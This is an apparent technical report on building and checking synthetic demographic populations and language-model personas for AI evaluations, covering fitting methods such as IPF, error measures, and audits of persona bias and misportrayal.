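| Copulas | Records from a similar population and totals for the target | Associations borrowed from another place |
| Bayesian networks | Records, or knowledge of which attributes depend on which | New combinations from explicit assumptions |
| Deep generative models | Many individual records | New combinations of many attributes |

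Combinatorial optimisation starts with a random selection of real records, swaps one for another, and keeps the swap if the totals get closer to their targets. It repeats this until the fit is good enough. Every profile has a combination of attributes that some real person reported, but the method can't add kinds of people who are missing from the sample. *A Deep Generative Framework for Joint Households and Individuals Population Synthesis* (Qian, Gangwal and colleagues, 2024) cites a British project that performed poorly because it couldn't find enough people from minority ethnic groups. Alignment evaluations often need such small groups.

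Standard IPF can match totals for people or for households, but not both at once. Iterative proportional updating gives each household one weight, which all its members share. If the table has too few retired people, the procedure multiplies the weight of every household that contains one by the target number divided by the current number. It then adjusts for the next total, and keeps cycling through all of them.

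*Generating a synthetic population of individuals in households* (Lenormand and Deffuant, 2012) compares this procedure with a sample-free method, which builds households from published tables alone. On an artificial population of 1,310 French municipalities, the sample-free method fitted better, and the results of the sample-based method depended heavily on the quality of its sample. However, Lenormand and Deffuant had generated the artificial population with a version of the sample-free method. They argue that this didn't favor the sample-free method, but a real population would be a fairer test. Most chatbot evaluations can ignore households, except when family members share the system or use it on one another's behalf.

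Maximum-entropy methods choose the most even table that agrees with all the published figures. Evenness here means entropy, −Σp·ln(p), and the solution has the form

p(x) = exp(Σλⱼ·fⱼ(x)) / Z

Here fⱼ(x) is 1 if profile x fits the description in published figure j, such as "50 or over and online less often", and 0 otherwise. The algorithm adjusts the numbers λⱼ until the table matches every figure, and Z makes the shares add up to 1. If the only published figures are the two separate totals, age and internet use are independent in the most even table, which contains 120 older, infrequent users. Adding the figure that 24% of users belong to that group gives the correct table. So maximum entropy still requires cross-tabulations to get the associations right.

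Pachet and Zucker (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Relaxation of Multi-Way Cardinality Constraints for Synthetic Population Generation*, compared maximum entropy with a generalised form of raking on a Pew survey of 5,626 Americans. They used between 4 and 40 attributes and supplied totals for single attributes, pairs and triples. Raking was competitive on small problems, but maximum entropy became better as the number of attributes and triples grew.

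*Scalable Maximum Entropy Population Synthesis via Persistent Contrastive Divergence* (Degli Esposti, 2026) reports errors in that comparison of about 21% for raking and under 5% for maximum entropy with 40 attributes. In a separate benchmark with 15 Italian attributes, raking put most of the weight on a few records. The effective sample size, which is 1/Σw² when the weights w add up to 1, fell to 1.2% of the actual sample size. Personas drawn from such a table would repeat the same few people. A table with four or five attributes is less likely to have this problem.

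Copulas separate the distribution of each attribute from the way attributes vary together. The modeller converts each value to its rank in the sample, so that an income becomes "higher than 80% of people", and fits a model of how the ranks vary together. The modeller then draws ranks for new profiles from this model and converts them to actual values using the target population's totals for each attribute. Ranks suit age and income better than attributes without a natural order, such as native language.

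In *Copula-based transferable models for synthetic population generation*, Jutras-Dubé, Al-Khasawneh and colleagues (2023) used American census survey data to transfer models from one region to another and from larger areas to smaller ones. Machine-learning models combined with copulas consistently had smaller errors than iterative proportional fitting (IPF) in these transfers. They also produced combinations of attributes that were missing from the original sample. But the method assumes that attributes are related in the same way in both populations.

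A Bayesian network builds a profile one attribute at a time. In the example, it would first draw an age, with a 60% chance of being under 50. It would then draw internet use, with a 90% chance of daily use for younger people and 40% for older people. This reproduces the four correct shares. With more attributes, each depends directly on only a few others, so the probability tables stay small. Pachet and Zucker note that a Bayesian network doesn't guarantee correct totals, and Qian and colleagues report that some researchers therefore rake the results afterwards.

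Deep generative models use neural networks to learn the joint distribution. A variational autoencoder learns to compress each record into a few numbers and reconstruct it, then generates synthetic people from new numbers. In a generative adversarial network, one network generates records and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Chapuis and colleagues warn that deep models do worse when records are few, incomplete or inconsistent, as is usual in this field. These models also normally reproduce the population they were trained on. Qian and colleagues trained theirs on records from all of Delaware, then adjusted it to the totals of individual census tracts.

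IPF is usually good enough for five or six attributes and a few thousand survey responses. At that size, sample quality matters more than the choice of algorithm.

### Choosing the population and the attributes

Most of these methods were developed to describe residents, but an alignment evaluation usually concerns a system's users. Suppose half of a country's adults are under 50, and 60% of them use the chatbot, compared with 40% of older adults. Then 60% of its users are under 50, as in the example. An evaluator who fitted the table to the census would put that share at 50%. If internet use within each age group stayed the same, the estimated failure rate would be 4.2% rather than 3.6%.

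For current users, account records may supply totals for country, language and frequency of use. A national survey that asks about AI use can add age and education. If the claim is about people who will use the system after it launches in a new country, no such data exist, so the evaluator can only use associations measured elsewhere.

Naszodi argues that IPF is suitable for completing a table for a sampled population, but not for constructing one for a hypothetical population. Its inventors warned that it was "not by itself useful for prediction". Naszodi's example uses marriage between Americans with different levels of education as a sign of social cohesion. In an analysis with IPF, cohesion appears to fall steadily from 1980 to 2010. With a method that holds a different measure of association constant, it appears to rise and then fall, which agrees better with surveys of what people want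 in a partner. Forecasts of a chatbot's future users could also depend on which measure is held constant, so the evaluator should try more than one.

The attributes also have to suit the task, as Batzner and colleagues recommend. Censuses record age, sex, education and employment, but seldom dialect, experience with AI, distress or the purpose of a conversation. Purpose could matter for a medical chatbot, which might respond differently to a parent asking about a child than to an adult patient. The table can omit an attribute if the system is unlikely to treat people differently because of it.

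Leaving attributes out matters because each one added multiplies the number of combinations. Eight of the demographic attributes in the Animarium populations already allow 161,280 combinations. Degli Esposti decides which attributes to model together by measuring how much the distribution of one changes with another. He uses total variation distance, the share of people who would have to switch category to make two distributions equal. For the economic sector in which Italians work, the median distance was 0.35 for education and 0.15 for sex, so education was the better predictor. But the census doesn't publish the necessary table for municipalities, so Degli Esposti had to use sex instead.

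Evaluators will often find their data split across sources. One source may cover dialect and another distress, with no record of how the two are related. According to *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025), this fragmentation makes it impossible to reconstruct realistic, integrated personas from existing large datasets. Chapuis and colleagues point out that when a modeller samples from separate tables, variables become independent in the synthetic population if the tables don't record how they are related. The personas will then behave as if dialect and distress were unrelated, even though nobody chose that assumption.

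### Using a survey of users as the seed

A developer can avoid some of this by surveying its own users. It could ask a random sample for their age, education, dialect, experience with AI and reasons for using the system, and perhaps ask them to complete a short distress questionnaire. It would then use IPF to weight the respondents to match the totals in account records and national surveys. Because each respondent answers all the questions, the seed shows how distress, dialect and purpose are related in real people.

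If the survey doesn't cover everything, the developer can combine it with another one. Degli Esposti did this for 23 questions on health and attitudes, giving each artificial Italian the full set of answers from one real respondent, usually of the same sex, broad age group and education. Copying the whole set preserves the relationships among those answers. It also assumes that, among people of the same sex, age group and education, the answers are unrelated to the rest of the profile. For example, the copied answers contain no information about differences between neighbourhoods.

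Copying survey respondents doesn't create new evidence. Degli Esposti reused each respondent dozens of times and calculated that confidence intervals for the copied attributes should be 2 to 20 times as wide as intervals based on the number of artificial people. Likewise, 10,000 personas built from 500 survey responses contain no more information about users' dialects than the 500 responses do.

Even with a good survey, parts of the table rest on assumptions. Users in distress may be less likely to answer, and IPF can't correct for this directly because there is no official total for distressed users. If 2% of users are in serious distress, a survey of 1,000 will include only about 20 of them, too few to show how distress varies with age and dialect. The developer could invite more people from small groups like this one, but would then need a separate estimate of each group's real size. Purpose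 and distress also change from one conversation to the next, so for a claim about conversations, it would be better to ask users at the start of a random sample of conversations than to ask each user once.

The evaluator can test how much these assumptions matter by building several tables, for example one with half the measured share of distressed users and one with twice that share, and reporting the range of results. If the conclusion holds for every table, a better survey is unlikely to change it.

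Social media posts can also supply attributes that censuses lack. *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025) extracts personas from real posts, then selects a set to match a population. It uses importance sampling, which favours personas from under-represented parts of the distribution, and optimal transport, which matches one distribution to another with the least total movement. The resulting personas outperformed widely used sets on seven tasks. However, people who post publicly may differ from a chatbot's users in ways that the matching doesn't measure.

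A language model could also generate the missing survey records. Anderson and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, write thousands of health survey records for Colorado and Mississippi without seeing any examples, then used the records as IPF seeds. The models captured the broad differences between the states but greatly underestimated how many people had no health insurance. After fitting, the average divergence from the real survey's distributions was 0.020 to 0.026, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. Using real survey records as the seed reduced it to 0.007, but this comparison favors the real records because the same survey was also the benchmark.

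These averages compare one attribute at a time, so they don't show whether the models combined the attributes correctly, and correct combinations are the main thing a seed has to supply. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the invented records could supplement a real survey but not yet replace one.

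## Checking the profiles against the real population

Because correct totals don't guarantee correct combinations, the evaluator has to measure how far the table's combinations are from the real ones. The simplest measure is the total absolute error (TAE):

TAE = Σ|nᵢ − n̂ᵢ|

Here nᵢ is the number of people in cell i of the reference table, and n̂ᵢ is the number in the synthetic table. For the invented chatbot with 1,000 users, the fitted table can serve as the reference:

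| Invented figures | Under 50, online daily | Under 50, less often | 50 and over, online daily | 50 and over, less often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted table | 540 | 60 | 160 | 240 |
| Independent table | 420 | 180 | 280 | 120 |
| Difference | −120 | +120 | +120 | −120 |

The total absolute error is 480. Each misplaced person counts twice, once in the cell they are in and once in the cell they should be in, so 240 people (24%) would have to move to make the tables agree. The error in the row and column totals is zero, since both tables have 600 users under 50 and 700 who are online daily.

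Total absolute error grows with the size of the population. The standardised root mean square error (SRMSE) avoids this by dividing the typical error in a cell by the average cell size. With k cells:

SRMSE = √(Σ(nᵢ − n̂ᵢ)² / k) / (Σnᵢ / k)

In the example, every cell is off by 120 and the average cell holds 250 people, so the SRMSE is 0.48. The SRMSE for the totals is again zero.

No single SRMSE value marks a good table, because SRMSE depends on chance and on the number of cells, including empty ones. Adding four cells that are empty in both tables would raise it from 0.48 to 0.68, even though the other cells stay the same. A random sample of 100 personas from the correct table will typically have an SRMSE of about 0.16, and a sample of 1,000 about 0.05. Random samples of the same size as the evaluator's persona set are therefore a useful baseline.

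Researchers also use different formulas under the same name. The one printed in *A Large Language Model for Feasible and Diverse Population Synthesis* (Lim, Yun and colleagues, 2025) divides each cell's error by that cell's own size before averaging. It gives 1.10 for the invented tables instead of 0.48, mainly because the number of younger, infrequent internet users rises from 60 to 180.

The total absolute error also limits how much a wrong mix of profiles can distort an evaluation. In the example, the chatbot's failure rate ranges from 1% to 10% across the four groups, so moving one person to another group changes that person's chance of a failure by at most nine percentage points. With 24% of people in the wrong cell, the composition error can't exceed 0.24 × 9, or about 2.2 points. The actual error is 0.6 points. If only 1% were in the wrong cell, the limit would be 0.09 points, and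 further work on the table would be a waste of time. The evaluator won't know the real failure rates in advance, but a first round of simulated conversations can give a rough range.

### Fitted and withheld data

Comparing a table with the totals used to fit it mostly shows that the fitting program worked. Even the independent table matches those totals exactly. A real test needs data that the evaluator kept out of the fit.

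One option is to withhold a cross-tabulation. Suppose a survey found that 24% of the chatbot's users are 50 or over and go online less than daily. The evaluator builds the table without this figure and then calculates the group's share from the table. The independent table gives 12%, and the fitted one gives 24%.

The evaluator can also withhold a whole variable. If the profiles are copies of survey records, the evaluator can take an answer that wasn't used in the fit, such as whether the person has asked a chatbot for medical advice, and compare it with the answers in another survey.

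If no other source exists, the evaluator can split the survey, build the table from one half and check it against the other. With 500 people in the second half, the estimate of a true 24% share has a margin of error of about ±3.7 percentage points, so the check can expose an error of 12 points but not one of 2. Both halves also share any flaw in recruitment. If the survey rarely reached people who are seldom online, the halves could agree closely and both be wrong.

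Some withheld data are too easy to predict. For example, almost any method that fits the table to age will get the share of retired people roughly right. Running the same check on a deliberately naive table, such as one that treats all attributes as independent, helps identify these cases. If the naive table also passes, the check has little value. After the checks, the evaluator can refit the final table with all the data.

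### Sampling zeros and structural zeros

A survey will miss some combinations of attributes that exist in the population. These are called sampling zeros. IPF can't fill them in, because it only multiplies the counts in the sample's cells, and multiplying zero gives zero.

A structural zero is a combination of attributes that can't occur or that nobody has. *Feasible and Novel Synthetic Population Generation with Tabular and Sequential Travel Attributes* (Abbasi, Patterson and Farooq, 2026) gives the example of a child with a driver's licence.

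If the evaluator leaves the sampling zeros empty, the test never includes those people, and they may be the ones whom the system treats worst. Generative models can fill the gaps, but they also invent people who couldn't exist. Modellers track this trade-off with two measures:

- Precision is the share of synthetic people whose combination of attributes occurs in the real population.
- Recall is the share of real people whose combination occurs at least once in the synthetic population.

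Calculating either one requires records for the whole population, which modellers almost never have. In *A Deep Generative Model for Feasible and Diverse Population Synthesis*, Kim and Bansal (2022) used a very large dataset in place of the population. They merged South Korean household travel surveys from 2010, 2016 and 2021 into 1,066,319 records with 13 attributes, including age, income, type of home, job and means of travel. They then took a random 5% of the records as the sample, trained several models on it, and had each model generate a population as large as the original.

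The sample contained 30,837 of the population's 264,005 combinations, or 11.7%. These were mostly the common ones, so they covered 56.4% of the people. Copying or reweighting the sample could never produce the combinations belonging to the other 43.6% of people. *Generating Feasible and Diverse Synthetic Populations Using Diffusion Models* (Tang, Lu and Feng, 2025) reports almost identical figures, 11.67% and 56.35%, but it uses the same Korean data, so it isn't independent confirmation.

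A developer that surveys its own users would have a much smaller sample, but probably fewer attributes too. Abbasi and colleagues tested such a case using seven attributes from a Montreal travel survey of 162,588 people. A 1% sample, about 1,600 people, contained 14.7% of the attribute combinations in the full survey, and those combinations covered 78.2% of the people. Judging by this result, a user survey of similar size could miss the exact combinations of about a fifth of users.

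Kim and Bansal tried to generate the missing people without the impossible ones. They reasoned that a sampling zero usually resembles somebody in the sample, perhaps differing only by one five-year age band, while a structural zero tends to be further away. The distances in their data followed this pattern, with some overlap. They therefore added a training penalty that increases with the average distance between each generated person and the most similar person in the sample.

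With this penalty, their variational autoencoder reached a recall of 79.9%. The sample covered 56.4% of the population, so the autoencoder added 23.5%, which is at least 54% of the people the sample had missed. Its precision was 79.2%, meaning that about 21% of the people it generated had combinations that never occur in the data. Their generative adversarial network (GAN) added 18.3% of the population, or at least 42% of the people missed. Its precision was 89.0%, so about 11% of the people it generated had such combinations.

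Choosing by SRMSE would have meant picking the wrong method. The penalty raised the GAN's precision from 79.7% to 89.0%, but SRMSE for pairs of attributes worsened from 0.064 to 0.094 for the GAN and from 0.127 to 0.218 for the autoencoder. Copying the sample had the lowest SRMSE, 0.020, because a large random sample gets nearly all the pairs right even when it lacks many combinations of 13 attributes.

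The precision figures are probably too low. Kim and Bansal count a combination as a structural zero if it is missing from their million records, but South Korea has about 52 million people, so some of the combinations they treat as impossible must exist.

In most alignment evaluations, researchers can remove many sampling zeros by merging similar categories before using a neural network. The Korean data divide age into 17 groups, but few chatbots would treat a 52-year-old differently from a 57-year-old, so merging those groups loses little useful information.

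Whether to generate the remaining personas depends on the claim the evaluation is meant to support. Recall matters more when the aim is to cover a range of users, because a human reader can discard an impossible persona. For estimating a failure rate, low precision is the bigger problem. At 79% precision, about 21 of every 100 personas could describe people who don't exist, and their conversations would count as much as the others in the estimate.

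An automatic filter for odd profiles, like the GPT-4 check that Castricato and colleagues used, removes structural zeros but may also remove profiles that match real people with unusual lives, such as a widow of 22 or a man who retired at 40. Before discarding a profile, an evaluator could look for its combination of traits in census records, and a person could read a sample of the rejected profiles.

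### Language models as population synthesisers

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about people, so they might be able to generate plausible combinations that the sample lacks. Lim and colleagues tested this on the same Korean data. They first gave GPT-4o example records and asked for more. It produced only 40,666 combinations, with a recall of 50.2%. Copying the sample would have covered more of the population. According to Lim and colleagues, the model repeatedly generated the most typical people.

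They had more success with a small version of GPT-2, a model from 2019. They turned each record into a series of sentences, one per attribute, and trained the model to write these descriptions. In one version, the attributes came in random order. In another, a Bayesian network set the order so that, for example, age came after education status, which helps predict it.

| Method | Source | Combinations generated | Recall | Precision |
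|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the sample | Kim and Bansal | 30,837 | 56.4% | 100% |
| Bayesian network | Kim and Bansal | 303,723 | 78.4% | 73.7% |
| Autoencoder with distance penalty | Kim and Bansal | 265,875 | 79.9% | 79.2% |
| GAN with distance penalty | Kim and Bansal | 155,586 | 74.7% | 89.0% |
| Diffusion model | Tang and colleagues | 288,862 | 83.8% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4o with examples | Lim and colleagues | 40,666 | 50.2% | 84.6% |
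| Fine-tuned GPT-2, random order | Lim and colleagues | 180,504 | 80.3% | 90.8% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2, network order | Lim and colleagues | 120,541 | 76.0% | 95.3% |

The fine-tuned models produced far fewer impossible people than most of the alternatives and covered a similar share of the real ones. Raising the temperature, which makes the model choose less likely words more often, increased recall and lowered precision, while training for longer did the opposite. Versions of GPT-2 up to nine times as large did no better.

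But the fine-tuned models got the proportions wrong. For pairs of attributes, the version with the network order had an SRMSE of 0.604, compared with 0.094 for a GAN in the same study. Its profiles were plausible, so an evaluator could use them as a pool, but would have to reweight them before estimating a failure rate.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model might cover more of the population from the same prompt. Anyone who wants to rely on a newer model can repeat the test by hiding most of a large survey, having the model generate people from the rest, and calculating recall and precision.

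Neither recall nor precision detects wrong proportions. Recall counts a combination as covered if a single synthetic person has it, even if thousands of people in the population do. The independent table for the invented chatbot includes all four combinations, and all four exist in the population, so its recall and precision are both 100% even though 24% of its people are in the wrong cell.

Abbasi and colleagues therefore propose count-aware measures. For each combination, they take the smaller of the real and synthetic numbers of people, add these up, and divide by the real population:

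Σ min(nᵢ, n̂ᵢ) / Σnᵢ

The independent table scores (420 + 60 + 160 + 120) / 1,000, or 0.76. When both tables contain the same number of people, this score equals one minus half the total absolute error per person. Its main advantage is that a modeller can also calculate it for just the combinations missing from the sample.

In the Montreal test, a GAN with a term that rewards it for turning different random inputs into different people recovered the most missing combinations (70.6%), but its count-aware score for them was only 57.9%. Its score over all combinations was 68.4%, so nearly a third of its synthetic people would have had to change combination to match the real population.

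### Audits of persona collections

A persona written by a language model may not be based on any table, or may mention attributes that its table lacks. Researchers have audited such personas by asking the models for the missing attributes, giving the personas questionnaires and comparing their daily routines with official statistics.

Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *The Personality Trap*, asked five models to describe a person based on that person's answers to a 24-question personality test, including their age, gender, race, religion, politics and three other attributes. Given 826 sets of answers, GPT-4o made 99.0% of its personas white and 0.1% conservative. Llama 3.2 3B made all of its personas white, male and heterosexual, while GPT-3.5 made 91% of its personas women. None of the five models produced a Muslim or Jewish persona in these runs. Each model repeated the task ten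 times with very similar results, so generating more personas would not have corrected the demographic imbalance.

The researchers then changed the answers to give each person the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour. The share of non-binary people rose from 29% to 89% with GPT-4o and from 3% to 97% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Amidei and colleagues know of no research linking the trait to LGBTQ+ identity, so the increase seems to reflect a stereotype in the models.

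The test answers came from GPT-4o simulating a group of young adults, so there are no real respondents whose race or politics could serve as a reference. However, 79% of that simulated group were women, and one model wrote them all as men. These models are old and current ones may choose differently, but the audit shows why an evaluator shouldn't leave important attributes for the persona writer to fill in.

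*Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* tested six ready-made public persona collections, including Nvidia's Nemotron-Personas. The researchers had three language models answer a Big Five personality questionnaire in character as 5,000 personas from each collection, then compared the answers with those of more than a million people from 223 countries and regions.

The six collections had average errors of 0.38 to 0.47 on a score that combines four measures of distance. Without any persona, the models had errors of 0.92 or more. Nemotron's error was 0.42, about the same as for personas GPT-4o generated on request. But Nemotron matched the human correlations between traits much less closely, with an average difference of 0.87 across four questionnaires, compared with 0.44 for Bavard, the best public collection.

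This is weak evidence about Nemotron's profiles because the answers also depend on the models that played the personas, and because a collection designed for one country shouldn't be expected to match a worldwide group of test-takers. The audit of Nemotron's Korean version is a better example of how to check composition because it compared the profiles' attributes directly with official statistics.

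The same researchers reweighted their collection of more than 160,000 personas based on blog posts. A language model first answered the Big Five questionnaire as each persona. Each persona's weight was the density of its answers among real people divided by the density of those answers among the personas. If a pattern of answers was twice as common among real people as among the personas, personas with that pattern got a weight of 2. The researchers drew candidates according to these weights, then refined the selection with optimal transport.

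The selected personas also did best on three questionnaires the researchers had withheld from the fit, with an average error about a third lower than Bavard's. For narrower populations, such as American high-school students or East Asians, an adapted version reduced the error by 19% compared with the best public collection. Correlations between traits were still inaccurate, off by about 0.36 on average.

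Weights of this kind have a subtler problem. They depend on how a language model answers in character, so they can compensate for the model's own bias. If the model makes every persona too agreeable, the method will select unusually disagreeable personas until the average answer matches the human average. The error in the mix of personas then cancels the error in how the model plays them. The two errors may no longer cancel when a different model plays the personas, or when the personas talk to a chatbot instead of filling in a questionnaire.

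It is also useful to check daily routines, because personas can match census totals without spending their time as real people do. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, simulated a week of activities for 1,000 personas from a census-aligned pool and used the results to train an assistant that decides when to interrupt its user. They report that the activities align with real time-use statistics. For an assistant like this, the comparison needs to cover each activity separately, since a good overall match can hide a large error in one, such as paid work. It should also cover each group separately, since the average could be right even if retired personas work too much and employed ones too little.

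### When the narrative changes the profile

A language model can introduce errors when it turns a correct demographic table into text. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* gives the best evidence of this. The researchers sampled 1,000 profiles per US state from census data on the joint distribution of age, sex, race and state. Language models then expanded the profiles by adding objective attributes such as income and occupation, chosen from fixed categories, by adding subjective attributes such as politics and hobbies, or by writing a free-form description of the person.

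Simulated votes moved further from real election results as the models added more to the personas. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote and played the personas, the plain census profiles came closest to the 2024 result, while the free-form descriptions made every simulated state vote Democratic. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections showed the same leftward shift. The shift also appeared when one model wrote the personas and another played them, which suggests that much of the bias comes from the persona text itself.

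The writers had instructions to stay consistent with the original attributes, so the age and race columns could remain correct throughout. The bias entered through the rest of the descriptions, which became more positive as they grew longer, with many words like "love", "proud" and "community" and few signs of hardship. This could matter more to an alignment evaluation than the political drift, because a test population without debt, illness or loneliness leaves out many of the people whom a harmful answer could hurt most.

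A persona's narrative can also contradict its attributes in the table. Suppose the invented evaluator uses a language model to write 1,000 personas from the fitted table, 240 of them for older people who go online less than daily. Because the model tends to write lively characters, it gives 80 of the 240 a morning routine of video calls and news sites. A simulator will probably play these 80 as experienced internet users. If the chatbot then treats them like older people who are online daily, its estimated failure rate falls from 3.6% to about 3.0%. This is almost the same error as treating age and internet use as independent, but checking the original table would not reveal it.

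An evaluator can look for this by recovering the attributes from the text:

1. Remove the sentences that state the attributes outright, and keep the rest of the persona.
2. Ask readers who haven't seen the profiles to choose a category for each attribute, with "can't tell" as an option. The readers can be people or a language model other than the one that wrote the personas.
3. Compare each recovered attribute with the original profile.
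4. Build a table from the recovered combinations and calculate its total absolute error and SRMSE.
5. Have the readers judge attributes that the profile left open, such as politics, income and health, and compare the results with survey data.

In the example, readers who made no mistakes would recover a table of 540, 60, 240 and 160. Its total absolute error is 160 and its SRMSE is 0.23. Both were zero before the model added the narrative. If a persona is so short that readers often choose "can't tell", the text hasn't contradicted the profile, so this isn't necessarily a fault, but the simulator will have to fill in more.

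Readers make mistakes, so the test needs a baseline. The same readers could judge short self-descriptions by real people whose attributes are known. If they misjudge internet use in 15% of these and in 16% of the personas, the narratives probably add little error. If they guess ethnicity correctly from a persona's hobbies far more often than from a real person's, the writer has probably used stereotypes.

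In a related test, Amidei and colleagues had their personas retake the personality questionnaire. The scores were nearly unchanged, partly because the descriptions often paraphrased the questions. GPT-4o's personas averaged 3.06 out of 6 for neuroticism, compared with 3.08 in the original answers, and 2.16 for extraversion, compared with 2.26. But recovering the input attributes is not enough, because 99% of these same personas were white, a bias that the fifth step would have exposed.

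If the personas fail, the simplest remedy is to reduce them to plain lists of attributes, which give the language model fewer chances to invent biographical details. Where the evaluation needs more detail, the evaluator can take it from the answers of real survey respondents, so that hardship and political views appear about as often as they do in the survey. Individual personas that contradict their profiles need replacements written from the same profiles, because deleting them would change the mix of profiles set by the table.

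## How answers from demographic personas differ from people's answers

Even when a persona that lists only demographic attributes accurately describes a real kind of person, the language model playing it can answer differently from that person. Most of the evidence on this behaviour error comes from surveys, because thousands of people with known attributes have already answered the questions. The results apply most directly to simulated raters, which also pick from fixed options, and don't cover dialect or other features of conversation.

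### The case for demographic personas

The practice goes back to a 2023 study by Argyle and colleagues. According to Chen and colleagues, the study showed that models prompted with respondents' backgrounds can reproduce aggregate patterns in US political surveys. However, the backgrounds included political attributes such as party, which make answers to political questions much easier to predict. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), a review, warns that supplying party or earlier attitudes changes the task if the intended application will use only demographics.

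The strongest recent argument for the method is statistical and comes from *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which compared ways of estimating what share of a group would find an online comment toxic. To establish the true shares, at least 50 members of the group judged each of 120 comments for themselves. Language models and a separate set of people then estimated the shares without seeing those judgments.

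One estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own judgments. The models also guessed what a group would think better than individual people did, even people who belonged to the group.

A model can estimate a group's opinion more accurately than a small sample of its members can, because individual answers vary. If 60% of women would call a comment toxic, one randomly chosen woman's yes or no is an unbiased estimate of that share, with a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Averaging the answers of k women reduces the variance to 0.24/k. A model's estimate is biased but hardly changes from run to run. Its mean squared error is lower than that of the women's average when its squared bias plus its variance is less than 0.24/k.

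Matching k annotators is a low standard when k is small. The average of four women's answers would typically miss the true share by about 24 percentage points, compared with 5 points for 100 women, so a model that matches a handful of annotators is still far less accurate than a proper sample.

The advantage also shrinks for small groups. On a second dataset, in which more than 100 people rated each chatbot conversation for safety, one model's errors grew as the groups became more specific and were generally larger for less common racial groups. On the toxicity comments, people were better than most of the models at judging how men's and non-binary people's reactions to a particular comment differ, and tests of unequal treatment depend on this kind of difference.

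Amin and colleagues asked the models to estimate a percentage instead of answering as personas. A model might correctly estimate that 60% of women would object to a comment, but object all 100 times when told to play 100 different women. An evaluator who needs only a group's average judgment should therefore consider asking the model for the share directly.

### Variation within and between groups

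The variance of the answers to a question has two parts. If group g makes up a share w of the population, and its answers have mean μ(g) and variance σ²(g), then

Total variance = Σw·(μ(g) − μ)² + Σw·σ²(g)

where μ is the mean for the whole population. The first sum is the between-group variance, which comes from differences between the groups' averages. The second is the within-group variance, which comes from disagreement among members of the same group. Dividing the between-group variance by the total gives η² (eta-squared), the share of the variation that group membership explains.

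Flattening means that the within-group variance is too small. Over-determination means that η² is higher for the simulated answers than for the human ones. The two can be the same effect, as this invented example shows. Two equally large groups answer a question on a scale from 1 to 10, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points among real people. Variances are scaled so that the human total is 1.

| Invented answers | Between-group variance | Within-group variance | Explained by group | Gap between averages |
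|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.10 | 0.90 | 10% | 1.6 points |
| Same averages, too little variation | 0.10 | 0.06 | 62.5% | 1.6 points |
| Gap doubled, same variation | 0.40 | 0.90 | 31% | 3.2 points |
| Gap halved, too little variation | 0.025 | 0.06 | 29% | 0.8 points |

In the second row, both groups' averages match those of real people, but group membership seems to explain six times as much of the variation. In the last row, the simulation halves the real gap between the groups, yet η² nearly triples. A high η² therefore doesn't prove that a simulation exaggerates the differences between groups. Two studies of the same simulation could both be right even if one reported over-determination and the other reported compressed gaps.

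Yes-or-no questions work differently, because a group's average determines its variance. A model that gives every simulated person the most common answer in their group can exaggerate a difference between groups or erase it. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another would say yes. In the simulation, everyone in the first group says yes and everyone in the second says no, so a 20-point gap becomes a 100-point gap. If the real shares were 70% and 60%, everyone in both simulated groups would say yes and the gap would disappear.

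### How to detect exaggerated gaps

To find out whether a simulation exaggerates group differences, the evaluator should compare the gaps between groups in simulated and human answers, in scale points or percentage points. The gaps should keep their signs, so that a simulation that reverses a difference isn't counted as accurate just because the size is right. The evaluator should compare within-group variances separately to measure how much the simulation flattens differences among members of the same group.

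Standardising answers can exaggerate the gaps between simulated groups. To compare questions with different scales, *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) divides the simulated answers by their own standard deviation and the real answers by theirs, then ranks the questions by how much two groups differ. This may work for ranking, but flattening shrinks the simulated standard deviation and so enlarges the standardised gap. In the second row of the table, the gap would rise from 0.6 to 1.6 standard deviations although the groups are still 1.6 points apart. Dividing both sets of answers by the human standard deviation avoids the problem.

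Small samples also make groups look too different. If k groups don't differ at all, η² in a sample of n people is still (k − 1)/(n − 1) on average, which for seven groups is 6% with 100 people and close to zero with 10,000. An evaluator who compares 100 simulated people with a large survey will therefore find some over-determination even if the simulation is perfect. For a fair comparison, the evaluator can draw many human samples of the same size as the simulated one and calculate η² for each. The gap between the highest and lowest of several groups needs to be compared in the same way.

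### Misportrayal, flattening and caricature

A simulated group's answers can also err towards what outsiders think of that group. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested for this with 3,200 people, four language models and 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. For each question and identity, it compared 100 answers from members of the group, 100 from outsiders and 100 from each model.

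Six measures of the free-text answers, based on wording, meaning or position on a five-point scale, give 24 comparisons across the four models. On the question of what it is like to have a given identity in American society, the models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to group members' own answers in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. In the role of someone with impaired vision, GPT-4 gave one answer about immigration that focused on not being able to see images of crowds at the border.

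On two political questions, which give 48 comparisons, the count was 32 for non-binary people, 26 or 27 for women, Generation Z and people with impaired vision, and 15 for White people. The effect did not appear when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic or to rephrase it positively. Identity made little difference to the answers in those tasks, so a simulated rater with a narrow task may not misportray a group, but its persona may also add little.

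The models' answers were also less varied than people's for nearly every identity and measure. In 100 answers, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three of the five positions on the scale. When describing life as a non-binary person, the models often gave the same difficulty of other people ignoring their pronouns, while one human participant described using both "he" and "they". These models date from 2023, so the counts are weak evidence about current ones. The comparison with outsiders is still worth copying, because an ordinary accuracy score can't distinguish a stereotype from a random mistake.

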